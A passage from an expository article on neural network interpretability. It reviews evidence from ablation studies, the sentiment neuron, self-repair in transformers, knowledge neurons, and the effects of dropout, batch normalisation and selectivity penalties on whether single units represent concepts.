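The search makes random choices, such as the noise in the first image and the shifts at each step, that depend on a number called the seed. A researcher should repeat the search with several seeds and from several photographs, and should publish all the resulting images, not just the most attractive one. Features that appear every time are better candidates for what the unit responds to than features that appear once. The researcher should also fix the stopping point beforehand. Geirhos and colleagues note that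 there is no principled way to choose it, and that researchers commonly go by what looks best. In the nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues instead stopped each search based on the level of activation it had reached, which made the images of different units comparable.

Suppose the images generated for a unit show yellow and black stripes from every starting point, and its highest-activating photographs are mostly of bees. The unit might detect bees, or it might detect yellow and black stripes on anything. A researcher can write down what each hypothesis predicts for photographs of striped scarves, warning tape, bees in black and white, and bees so far away that their stripes blur, and then record the activations. If the scarves and tape activate the unit as strongly as the bees do, and the bees without visible stripes don't activate it, then "bee" was the wrong label.

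## Removing a unit to see whether the concept is lost

Recording a unit's activations for bees, scarves and warning tape shows what the unit responds to, but even the idle wing unit in the toy bird classifier would pass this test. To test Freiesleben's second condition, functional role, researchers have to interfere with the network. Usually they ablate the unit, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and look for correct answers that become wrong.

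### How to run an ablation

1. Measure the trained network's accuracy on photographs that it didn't see in training, separately for each class.
2. Fix the unit's activation at one value for every photograph. In a convolutional network, this means the unit's whole map.
3. Run the same photographs through the network again, without retraining it.
4. Compare the accuracies before and after.
5. Do the same with units picked at random, and with random directions.

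The value chosen in step 2 affects the result. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for 90% of photographs and 10 for the rest. Fixing it at 0 changes the calculation for only a tenth of the photographs. Fixing it at its mean of 1, which it never outputs, changes the calculation for all of them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared the two options on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The mean did significantly more damage, so they used zero. A third option, resample ablation, gives the unit the activation it had for some other input. This is a value the unit does produce, but the result depends on which input supplies it.

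Whether accuracy is measured overall or per class matters even more. If the test set has 365 equally common classes, accuracy on one class can fall from 100% to zero while overall accuracy drops by only 0.27 percentage points.

Removing random directions serves as a control for the single-unit claim. To remove one, a researcher rotates the layer's activations at random, as in the control for network dissection, sets one rotated coordinate to zero, and reverses the rotation. If this did as much harm as deleting a unit, units would have no special role in the network's calculations, whatever their activations looked like.

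### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the units that respond most selectively to one class are also the most important to a network's performance. They used a small network for MNIST handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For every unit, they calculated the class selectivity index and how much ablating the unit changed the network's loss on the test images. They then computed the rank correlation between the two measures, which would be 1 if more selective units were always more important and 0 if there were no relationship.

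Morcos and colleagues found that the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network. Removing many of the highly selective units in the digit network had almost no effect, and selective units in the ImageNet network were no more important than others. The researchers concluded that methods that focus on selective units, such as activation maximisation, may be misleading.

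The negative relationship between selectivity and importance (−0.428) came almost entirely from the early layers. In the later layers, where one would look for units that stand for objects, the two were unrelated. Defects in the selectivity index don't explain the result, because the findings were similar with mutual information, which is also high for units that carry information about several classes.

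This result does not settle the single-unit claim, for two reasons. First, the loss is averaged over all classes, so a unit that the network needs for one class in a thousand will look unimportant. Second, the index measures selectivity for classes, not concepts. A perfect wheel unit would score low because it would respond to cars, buses and bicycles alike. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not test units selective for features.

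They also removed more and more units in random order. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new photographs kept their accuracy better as units were removed than the five that did worst. Networks that depend less on any one unit therefore seem to perform better, at least overall.

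### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit ablations and measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Unit 115 in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15.

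Every class has the same number of test photographs, so overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. A drop of 0.2 points in the average is therefore a drop of 0.2 × 365 = 73 points in the sum. The two classes account for 38 of these points, or about half. This share is rough because the published accuracies are rounded (the sum could be anywhere from about 37 to 110) and because slight improvements in a few classes offset some of the losses. Even with this uncertainty, the losses are mostly in scenes that contain beds.

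Other units follow the same pattern as the bed unit. Removing any single unit in the three plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. But for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over ten points, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. In a version of the network trained on ImageNet, a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common except lettering.

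With 365 classes, the worst-hit class will show some loss by chance even if the removed unit does nothing, so the test needs controls. When Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units, the worst losses were smaller. Removing random sets of units hardly changed the accuracy on any given class. They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced a given class's accuracy. Averaged over all classes, removing five units this way lowered that accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40.

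These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, since Zhou and colleagues also found that selective units tend to matter less for overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more it mattered to the class it affected most. Units that better matched a labelled concept, as measured by IoU, also tended to cause larger losses when removed, though this correlation was weaker. Zhou and colleagues suggest that concept units contribute to many classes. A unit that detects beds, for example, would help the network recognise bedrooms, hostels and hotel rooms.

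Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the concepts a unit matches predict its role in the network. They trained five copies of the network from different random weights. Using the units of three copies, they fitted a simple model to predict which of the 365 classes would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed, based only on how well the unit matched each of about 1,200 concepts. The model predicted the right class for 38.7% of the units in the other two copies. The concepts a unit matches therefore predict much, but not nearly all, of what the network uses it for.

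### Removing twenty units at once

In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed larger groups of units from VGG-16, the scene classifier they had dissected. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on a given class. They ranked them using training photographs and measured the final effect on different photographs, so that units that looked important by luck would not inflate it. For a single class, they measured accuracy with a balanced two-way test, such as "ski resort" or not.

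| Units removed | "Ski resort" or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 of the layer's 512 units, or 4%, left the network barely better at recognizing ski resorts than one that never answered "ski resort", which would score 50% on the two-way test. Keeping only those 20 units preserved most of its accuracy on the class. Across classes, removing each class's own top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average.

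The 20 units also help the network recognise other scenes. Removing them lowered average accuracy across the 365 classes by 0.7 points. That adds up to about 256 points, of which "ski resort" can account for at most 100, so the rest must come from other classes. This makes sense because the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which appear in many other scenes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units important to many classes matched labelled concepts best.

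Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on the class and looked up their labels afterwards, so the experiment shows how few units a class depends on. It doesn't show that removing the units labelled "snow" would stop the network from using snow. One could test that by removing all of those units and comparing the new errors on photographs of the same class with and without snow.

Bau and colleagues started from a labelled concept, trees, in their experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches from random numbers. They ranked the units of one layer by how well their activations matched the trees in the finished pictures, then switched off the top 20. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 door units added doors that suited the building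 in size and style, but almost never put one in the sky or on a tree.

This is close to what Freiesleben asks for, since the units are active when the network draws trees, and removing them removes trees. But the result holds for a set of units, not a single one, and removing all 20 still left nearly half of the tree area. In a similar generator for kitchens, a window unit was often inactive while the network drew a large window, so other units can evidently produce windows too.

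Removing ten well-chosen units from AlexNet lowered its accuracy on a class by over 40 points, and removing 20 from VGG-16 lowered its accuracy on "ski resort" nearly to chance. Freiesleben finds the classifier results unconvincing. He reads Zhou and colleagues as showing that removing one unit lowers accuracy on a class by around 8% on average, and infers that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would probably make it only slightly worse at detecting airplanes. That inference doesn't follow, given how much accuracy fell when several units were removed together. The 37 units might do less harm because they are chosen by label rather than for their effect, but neither study removed all the units with one label from a classifier. ResNet also has no "airplane" output, so the test would have to use classes such as "airfield" and "hangar".

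His claim about single units is better supported. The most damaging removal, that of the waterfall unit, lowered accuracy on its class by 50 points. Removing the bed unit lowered accuracy on bedrooms by 15 points, so the network still recognised most of the bedrooms it had recognised before. The results are consistent with a code in which each class depends on a few dozen units, each of which contributes to several classes.

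### Why a small effect may mean redundancy

Suppose two wing units, A and B, each output 5 when a wing is in view, and a later unit switches on if A + B is greater than 4. The later unit still switches on if either A or B is removed, but not if both are. A third unit, C, also outputs 5 for wings but has no connection to the later unit. If researchers remove one unit at a time, A, B and C all look useless, although the network relies on A and B.

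Removing units together is the only way to tell whether several units carry a concept redundantly or none do, but there are too many combinations to try them all. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and over 22 million sets of three. Both shortcuts described above, removing the worst unit at each step and ranking units by their individual effects, start by removing single units, so they would tend to miss A and B. A large loss is good evidence that the network used the removed units, but finding no loss is only weak evidence that it didn't.

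### The sentiment neuron

Freiesleben supports his doubts with a case from language. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network reads text one character at a time and updates the activations of its 4,096 units after each character. One of these units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

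Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. The reviews were positive at 1 ("Best hammock ever!") and negative at −1, although some of the negative ones still contained friendly sentences. This shows that the unit can influence the text, but not that the network needs it, since other units might perform the same function if it were removed.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained classifiers on the network's final activations, with and without the sentiment unit, for four collections of reviews.

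| Activations given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the sentiment unit made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and classifiers trained on these sets usually did better on SST than the sentiment unit alone. Radford and colleagues had suggested that almost all the network's information about sentiment was in one unit. That may well be true, but the other units also contain much of the same information.

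Donnelly and Roegiest, however, deleted one number from the list they gave to a separate classifier, which they trained from scratch each time, so this was not an ablation in the sense used so far. The network still had its sentiment unit while it processed the review, and the other units may have received information about sentiment from it. Their result shows that this information is available elsewhere, but it does not show whether the network would generate different text without the unit, which Freiesleben's second condition concerns.

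Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of the SST reviews reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used all units from 91.8% to 52.2%. The final activations therefore seem to reflect the tone of the last few words more than the reviewer's verdict, at least in short texts.

### When later layers compensate

Redundant units do the same work all the time, but parts of a transformer can also contribute more after an earlier part is removed. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the logit (the raw score) of every possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate a layer's *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the right word. Removing the layer should lower that logit by at least this much, and probably more, because later layers also lose an input.

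McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on prompts that require factual recall, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer reduced the model's score for the right answer by less than the layer's direct contribution to that score. In their examples, removing one attention layer caused a later one to contribute substantially more to the right answer. They named the effect after the monster that grows new heads. Dropout can't explain it, because the model was trained without dropout. The model also doesn't learn during the experiment, since the later layer performs its usual calculation on a different input.

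Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when they removed single attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer. They measured it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several sizes and families, on both ordinary text and special prompts. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

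Perhaps 30% of this repair happens because the model divides the running total by a measure of its size before the last step. Suppose two parts add 8 and 2 towards the right word and the size is 10, so the logit is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Removing the second part should leave 0.8. But if the size also shrinks to 9, the first part contributes 8/9, or about 0.89, and the logit falls by 0.11 instead of 0.2. Whether the size shrinks depends partly on the value used for ablation. When Rushing and Nanda set one head's output to zero, the size shrank every time on the words where that head mattered most, but with resample ablation it shrank only 91% of the time.

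These experiments removed heads and whole layers, which are much larger than units, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that adds to the running total. If removing a unit from a language model has little effect, a researcher should also calculate the unit's direct effect. A large direct effect would suggest that the rest of the model compensated for the removal.

### Knowledge neurons

If single units in language models stood for facts, people could correct a model's mistakes by editing a few numbers. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) proposed a way to find such units. The method gives the model a fill-in-the-blank sentence that tests a fact and scores how much each unit contributes to the right answer. Suppressing the units it finds makes the model less likely to give that answer, and amplifying them makes it more likely. The paper notes that people also express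 knowledge in less direct ways than filling in blanks, and it leaves open whether a model can use the stored facts for reasoning.

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) also found redundancy, in sets of "degenerate" knowledge neurons. Suppressing some of the units in a set doesn't significantly reduce the probability of the right answer, but suppressing all of them does. To keep the search manageable, the study looked only for pairs, so it would have missed facts with three or more copies.

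A more damaging objection is that the method may not find facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applied it to grammar and found units for singular and plural. Suppressing the singular units in GPT-2 made singular verbs much less likely and left plural verbs almost unchanged. This result is as clear as any ablation result for facts, but whether a verb is singular or plural is not a fact about the world. The units found for a fact might likewise only make a certain word more likely in a certain kind of sentence. The effect was weaker in LLaMA-2, a larger model, which the paper attributes to each unit mattering less as models grow.

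*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) summarises later criticism that facts seem to be spread over many units, and that different questions about the same fact may activate different ones. If "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris is the capital of which country?" depended on different units, neither set would have the functional role of the fact. The paper recommends studying features instead of single neurons. It obtains these features by decomposing the activations of many neurons.

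### Recent results and what to compare them with

A large loss can also mislead, if the model needs the removed units for everything. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that masking four neurons in a model that takes both images and text severely corrupts its output. The four neurons were the same whichever category of object the test images showed, and masking four random neurons did almost nothing. Read literally, Freiesleben's second condition would give these neurons the functional role of every concept the model has. An ablation therefore has to damage the right concept and leave other concepts intact. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) also reports joint dependence. Masking critical neurons one at a time had minimal effect, but masking the whole set made the language model collapse.

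What one can conclude from removing neurons depends on what one measures afterwards. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) set the highest-ranked neurons in every layer to zero and measured how strongly the model's activations still pointed in the direction of an emotion. The score fell sharply with the first two to four neurons per layer and then hardly changed, even with 128. A few neurons per layer evidently contribute most of the activation in that direction, but the score measures only the model's internal state, so it doesn't show whether removing them changes what the model writes.

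*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) tested a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant. Removing it from three language models made a separate classifier worse at reading sentiment from their activations, while removing random directions lowered the classifier's score by at most 0.88 points. The classifier was trained before the removal and not retrained. This is the reverse of Donnelly and Roegiest's design and has the opposite weakness, since the classifier may fail because it relied on the removed direction, even if the same information remains elsewhere.

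Random directions can also be too easy a comparison. Activations may extend much further along an emotion direction than along a random one, so removing the emotion direction deletes more of the signal. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) therefore scales the removals to delete equal amounts. The paper also warns that if pushing activations along a direction changes the output, the model is sensitive to that direction but may not normally rely on it. The same caution applies to the hammock review.

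A model's design may affect how much damage it tolerates. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then removed the neurons the probe relied on most. In LLaVA-1.5, removing the top five reduced accuracy on questions about identifying objects from 100% to 91.7%. Removing only the top neuron, or five random ones, had no effect. Two other models tolerated far more damage. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons, about half of the layer, reduced PaliGemma's accuracy by one point, and zeroing 2,000 did not reduce Qwen2-VL's.

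The contrast is suggestive, but the samples are small. Over all 200 questions, LLaVA's accuracy fell by two points, a net loss of four answers, so the drop of 8.3 points may also reflect only about four answers. The other two models were tested on 100 questions each. Qwen2-VL got only 55% of them right before the removal and did slightly better afterward, so its score is weak evidence about what the neurons do. In one caption, Mann and colleagues also give an average drop of 30.1% for removing single neurons, which conflicts with the drops of at most half a point in their text. The probe selected neurons that predict correct answers, not neurons that respond to a particular object, so even a solid drop of eight points would show only that LLaVA depends on a few neurons for such questions, not that any of them stands for a concept.

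## Allowing for how regularisation spreads information over units

How much a network depends on any one unit is partly a result of how it was trained. Freiesleben and König argue that dropout and similar techniques force a network to spread its information across units. If they are right, testing single units in a network trained with dropout is of little use.

A network can become less dependent on a single unit in two ways. A bird classifier could have five wing units instead of one. This code is redundant but still local, because a researcher could read any one of the five. Or the classifier could have no wing units and represent "wing" as a pattern over many units that also respond to beaks, branches and sky, which is a distributed code.

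### What dropout does

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) describe dropout as a remedy for overfitting, which happens when a large network learns accidental patterns in a limited set of training examples.

1. For each training example, keep each unit with probability q, independently of the others, and set the rest to zero. For hidden units, q = 0.5 is close to the best choice in many networks.
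2. Run the example through the units that remain, and update only the weights that took part.
3. Make a new random selection for the next example.
4. After training, keep every unit and multiply its outgoing weights by q. The next layer then receives the same input as it did on average during training.

A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible selections of which units to keep, so dropout in effect trains a huge collection of smaller networks that share their weights. In one comparison on handwritten digits, the standard network had an error rate of 1.60% and a network with dropout had an error rate of 1.35%.

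### Why it spreads weight

Linear regression shows the effect most clearly. Suppose a model predicts a number y as a weighted sum of inputs x₁, x₂, … and dropout keeps each input with probability q. Let mᵢ be 1 if input i stays and 0 if it doesn't. The prediction is then

m₁w₁x₁ + m₂w₂x₂ + …

Its average over the random selections is q·Σ wᵢxᵢ. Each mᵢ has a variance of q(1−q), and the mᵢ are independent, so the variance of the prediction is q(1−q)·Σ wᵢ²xᵢ². The average squared error of a random prediction equals the squared error of its average plus its variance. Adding this up over all training examples gives

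expected loss = Σ (y − q·Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + q(1−q)·Σ wᵢ²‖xᵢ‖²

where the first sum runs over the examples and ‖xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squares of input i over all of them. The first term is the ordinary loss with the weights scaled by q. The second is a penalty that dropout adds, although nobody wrote it into the loss.

Now suppose that several inputs are exact copies of the same signal x, that q is 0.5, and that the average prediction has to equal x. The copies can share the work in different ways:

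| Number of copies | Weight of each | Average prediction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | x | 1·‖x‖² |
| 2 | 1 | x | 0.5·‖x‖² |
| 10 | 0.2 | x | 0.1·‖x‖² |

With n copies the penalty is ‖x‖²/n, so training with dropout favours using all the copies. An ordinary penalty on squared weights has the same effect. Without dropout, the copies' weights must add up to 1, and spreading them evenly over n copies rather than using one reduces the sum of their squares from 1 to 1/n.

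In a network, the copies are hidden units that training has to create, and each one takes up a unit that could have done something else. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, worked out the case of a linear network with one hidden layer. There dropout adds a penalty of

λ·Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the lists of weights on the two sides of hidden unit i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They show that this tends to make the weight lists of all hidden units equally long, so that no unit does much more of the work than the others.

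Real networks aren't linear, so the results may not carry over completely. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) analyses networks with ReLU units and finds that dropout differs from standard weight penalties in several ways. One of these differences also appears in the regression formula. If an input doubles and its weight halves, the dropout penalty stays the same, while a penalty on squared weights falls.

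### Copies or mixtures

Nothing in the regression example mixes concepts. Each of the ten copies carries the whole signal, so each would match "wing" as well as the original did. To find out what dropout does to a real network, one needs observations on which copies and mixtures differ:

| Observation | If training made copies | If training made mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit | Little damage | Little damage |
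| Record one unit | It responds to one concept | It responds to several |
| Count the units that match a labelled concept | As many as before, or more | Fewer |
| Remove every unit that responds to the concept | That concept is lost | Several concepts suffer |

Removing single units, the test that Freiesleben and König cite, can't tell the two apart.

Srivastava and colleagues designed dropout to break up groups of units that work only in combination. They compare such groups to conspiracies: ten conspiracies of five people are more likely to cause havoc than one that needs fifty people to play their parts. If each person turns up with probability 0.5, the chance that all fifty do is less than one in a quadrillion, but the chance that at least one group of five is complete is about 27%. Because a hidden unit's neighbours may be dropped during training, the designers expected each unit to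 compute something useful alone or with a few others, rather than simply copy another unit. Such a unit sounds more like a wing unit than like a small part of a pattern over two hundred units.

They also argue that many copies of each unit would be a poor defence against dropout, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to get it through a noisy channel. Suppose four units have to carry two independent signals, A and B, and two units drop out. If the units carry A, A, B and B, one signal is lost in two of the six possible cases. If they carry A, B, A + B and A − B, any two surviving units are enough to recover both signals. On this reasoning, dropout should favour having some units that mix signals.

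However, the next layer can only benefit from the mixture if it changes its calculation according to which units survived. If A and B survive, it can read A directly, but if A + B and A − B survive, it has to average them to recover A. A unit that adds up its inputs with fixed weights can't switch between these calculations. For such a unit, with signals of equal strength and q = 0.5, the best weights have a penalty of 0.5 whether the four units are copies or mixtures. The linear theory therefore gives no reason to prefer mixing, and it is hard to predict what a network with ReLUs will do.

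Two experiments suggest that regularisation spreads information by copying it across units. In one of them, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, find that when a network trains with dropout, the incoming weights of its hidden units tend to gather around a few separate directions. Units whose incoming weights point the same way respond to the same pattern, so this looks like copying, although the shared pattern could itself be a mixture of concepts.

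Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained small networks with one hidden layer to sort strings of 500 ones and zeros into ten classes, then counted the local codes. A hidden unit counted as a local code only if its activations for one class didn't overlap with its activations for the other nine, which is a far stricter standard than a high score on the class selectivity index. The average number of local codes per network was 18.4 without dropout, 16.1 when 20% of the hidden units were dropped out, 20.7 at 50%, 34.5 at 70% and 73.8 at 90%. With only ten classes, 73.8 local codes is about seven per class, so many units coded for the same class.

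Gale and colleagues suggest why this could happen. If a fifth of the units drop out each time, a fully distributed code always loses a fifth of its information, whereas a single local unit keeps all of its information four times out of five. Copies of that unit can preserve the information when it drops out.

The rise is large only at dropout rates that hardly anyone uses, and the average barely changes between 0% and 50%. The strings were also much easier to classify than photographs, because every member of a class had the same block of ones in the same place. Still, dropout did not force these networks to give up local codes, contrary to the common argument that it must.

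### Tests on trained networks

Morcos and colleagues also expected that a network with spare capacity could copy the information in a unit to several others. It would only need enough copies for the information to survive when the usual fraction of units is dropped in training. The network's accuracy should then hold until the experimenter removes that fraction of the units, and fall soon afterwards.

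They tested this on handwritten-digit networks trained with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout. Some networks learned from the true labels and others from randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Both kinds kept nearly all their accuracy on the training images until the fraction of units disabled exceeded the dropout fraction used in training. Beyond that point, the memorising networks soon began to fail. The networks trained on true labels were much more robust, and about equally so whatever their dropout fraction.

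Morcos and colleagues conclude that dropout does not stop networks from relying on single units once the fraction of units removed exceeds the fraction dropped in training. This is well supported for the memorising networks, but the evidence is weaker for ordinary networks, because raising their dropout rate from 10% to 30% made no visible difference to how many lost units they could tolerate. Something other than the dropout rate, perhaps the simplicity of the task, seems to have made them robust. The experiment also didn't look at what the units responded to, so the idea that several units hold copies of the same information remains a guess.

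The best evidence for mixing comes from Zhou and colleagues, because they both removed units and compared them with labelled concepts. Their AlexNet for recognising places already had the usual dropout in two fully connected layers near the output. They trained a second version that also dropped half the channels of the last convolutional layer, and it was 2% less accurate.

In this second version, removing any one channel of that layer did far less damage to the worst-hit class. Copies and mixtures would explain this equally well. But network dissection also found far fewer channels that matched a labelled concept, and copying should have kept their number the same or increased it. Dropout therefore seems to have replaced many concept units at this layer with mixtures.

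The layer below, which had no dropout of its own, changed in the opposite direction. Removing one of its channels now did more damage to the worst-hit class than before. Zhou and colleagues interpreted this as compensation. Information about particular classes evidently stayed concentrated where there was no dropout, so dropout in one layer doesn't spread information over units throughout the network. The bed and waterfall units, for example, came from the ordinary version of this network, which also had dropout, but not in the layer that contained them.

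This is only one network at one dropout rate. It had also lost some accuracy, so a few concept units may be missing because it learned its task less well. But it resembles the image classifiers in dispute much more than the networks of Gale and colleagues do.

A researcher who suspects that a unit has copies can also look for them directly. Copies have almost the same activations on every photograph, up to a constant factor, so their correlation is close to 1. If a layer was trained with 50% dropout and removing one unit has little effect, it makes sense to remove that unit together with all the units that correlate strongly with it. If there are no such units, copying is unlikely to explain the small effect.

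### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation speeds up training and also affects how information is spread over units. For each unit, it takes the activations over the current batch of training examples, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result by amounts the network learns. None of these steps involves concepts or drops any units.

Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation. The networks with it tolerated the removal of channels much better, and their channels were much less selective for single classes. But those channels carried more information about the class of an image, as measured by mutual information. Zhou and colleagues found a similar change when they added batch normalisation to every convolutional layer of their network. In all the layers, removing a channel did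 less harm to the class it affected most, while the network's overall accuracy was about the same as before.

This doesn't show that these channels mix concepts, since a unit that detected wheels perfectly would also have low class selectivity and carry information about several classes. Batch normalisation might produce more units like that, or it might produce units that respond to mixtures of unrelated things. We can't distinguish these possibilities using class selectivity or mutual information.

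Freiesleben cites Morcos and colleagues for the claim that dropout and batch normalisation reduce selectivity without reducing performance. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for batch normalisation. The support for his claim about dropout comes from Zhou and colleagues, but accuracy fell in their experiment.

### Penalising selectivity directly

Dropout and batch normalisation change many things besides selectivity, which makes it hard to say what selective units contribute. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore added selectivity to the network's training objective. They also wanted to avoid a weakness of ablation, which removes a unit after the others have developed alongside it and so can't show whether the network could have learned to do without such units.

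They measured selectivity with the class selectivity index and changed the loss to

loss = usual classification loss − α·S

where S is the mean index of the units in each layer, averaged over the layers. Averaging within layers first keeps the wide later layers from dominating. If α is negative, training pushes selectivity down, and if α is positive, training pushes it up. The output layer is exempt, since its units have to be selective. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network for each setting.

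| Network and photographs | Change in mean selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | None that is significant |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | About 2% lower |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5% lower |
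| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | About 1% lower |

Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18 the drop was significant even at the smallest setting tested (α = 0.1), and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. Most units were still active for at least 80% of images when accuracy had already begun to fall. The drop was therefore not caused by units becoming inactive for almost every image, which can also give a unit a high selectivity index.

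Even before any penalty, the average unit of ResNet18 was far from being a detector for one class. Its index of 0.35 means that its mean activation for its preferred class was only about twice its mean for the other classes.

The penalty applies only to single units, so training could lower their selectivity by rotating a layer, as in the control for network dissection. Every class could then keep a direction of its own while no single unit looked selective. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers. They also compared networks using a similarity measure that ignores rotations, and found that networks with and without the penalty differed from each other more than networks with the same penalty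 did. Training had evidently reduced selectivity in the layer as a whole, rather than just moving it between units.

These results are strong evidence that image classifiers don't need units devoted to single classes, but much weaker evidence about units for concepts. A penalty on class selectivity hardly affects a wheel unit that responds to twenty kinds of vehicle, and may even encourage such units, since many classes can share them. Conversely, a reward for class selectivity pushes units away from shared parts and towards single classes. Unsurprisingly, this does harm in early layers, where edges are useful for every class. But early layers can't be the whole explanation, because the results were similar when Leavitt and Morcos applied the regularisation term only to the last three layers. Testing the single-unit claim in the same way would require rewarding or penalising units for matching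 labelled concepts.

Whether less selectivity is better also depends on the test. Freiesleben reports a follow-up in which Leavitt and Morcos found that less selective networks were more robust to natural changes to the images, while more selective networks were more robust to images altered on purpose to mislead them.

### Selective units early in training

If networks can do without selective units, it is odd that ordinary training produces them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in a ResNet-50 through all 90 epochs (passes through the training photographs) of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers it fell within about three to five epochs and then settled at a lower level, but in the last group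 of layers it stayed high.

They then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the early and middle layers, at a strength (α = −20) that would have done serious harm in the earlier experiments. The network ended up clearly less accurate if they applied the penalty from the start, but did almost as well as a network without it if they waited just one epoch. With α = −1 from the start, accuracy hardly changed, but with α = −5 the network already did worse than one whose penalty began after the first five epochs, and with α = −10 it did significantly worse. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs did not help.

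The ablation results were similar. Removing the most selective units from the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, but at every stage it did less damage than removing random units from the same layers. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network first finds crude shortcuts and later learns better solutions, with the selective units in its early and middle layers left over from the first stage. In the first epochs, early and late layers have similar activations, as one would expect if the network were almost linear, and late layers could simply be passing on class information from early ones. The timing fits this account, but they have not shown why suppressing selectivity in the first epoch does lasting harm, and they only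 studied ResNets trained on ImageNet.

This is another reason not to rely on recordings when examining a finished network. A unit in a middle layer may respond strongly to one class because it once helped the network start learning. Such a unit would meet the co-activation condition but could fail the functional-role condition because the network no longer uses it. It would then look much like the idle wing unit in the toy bird classifier, which seemed contrived because there was no apparent reason for training to produce it.

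### What pulls concepts onto single units

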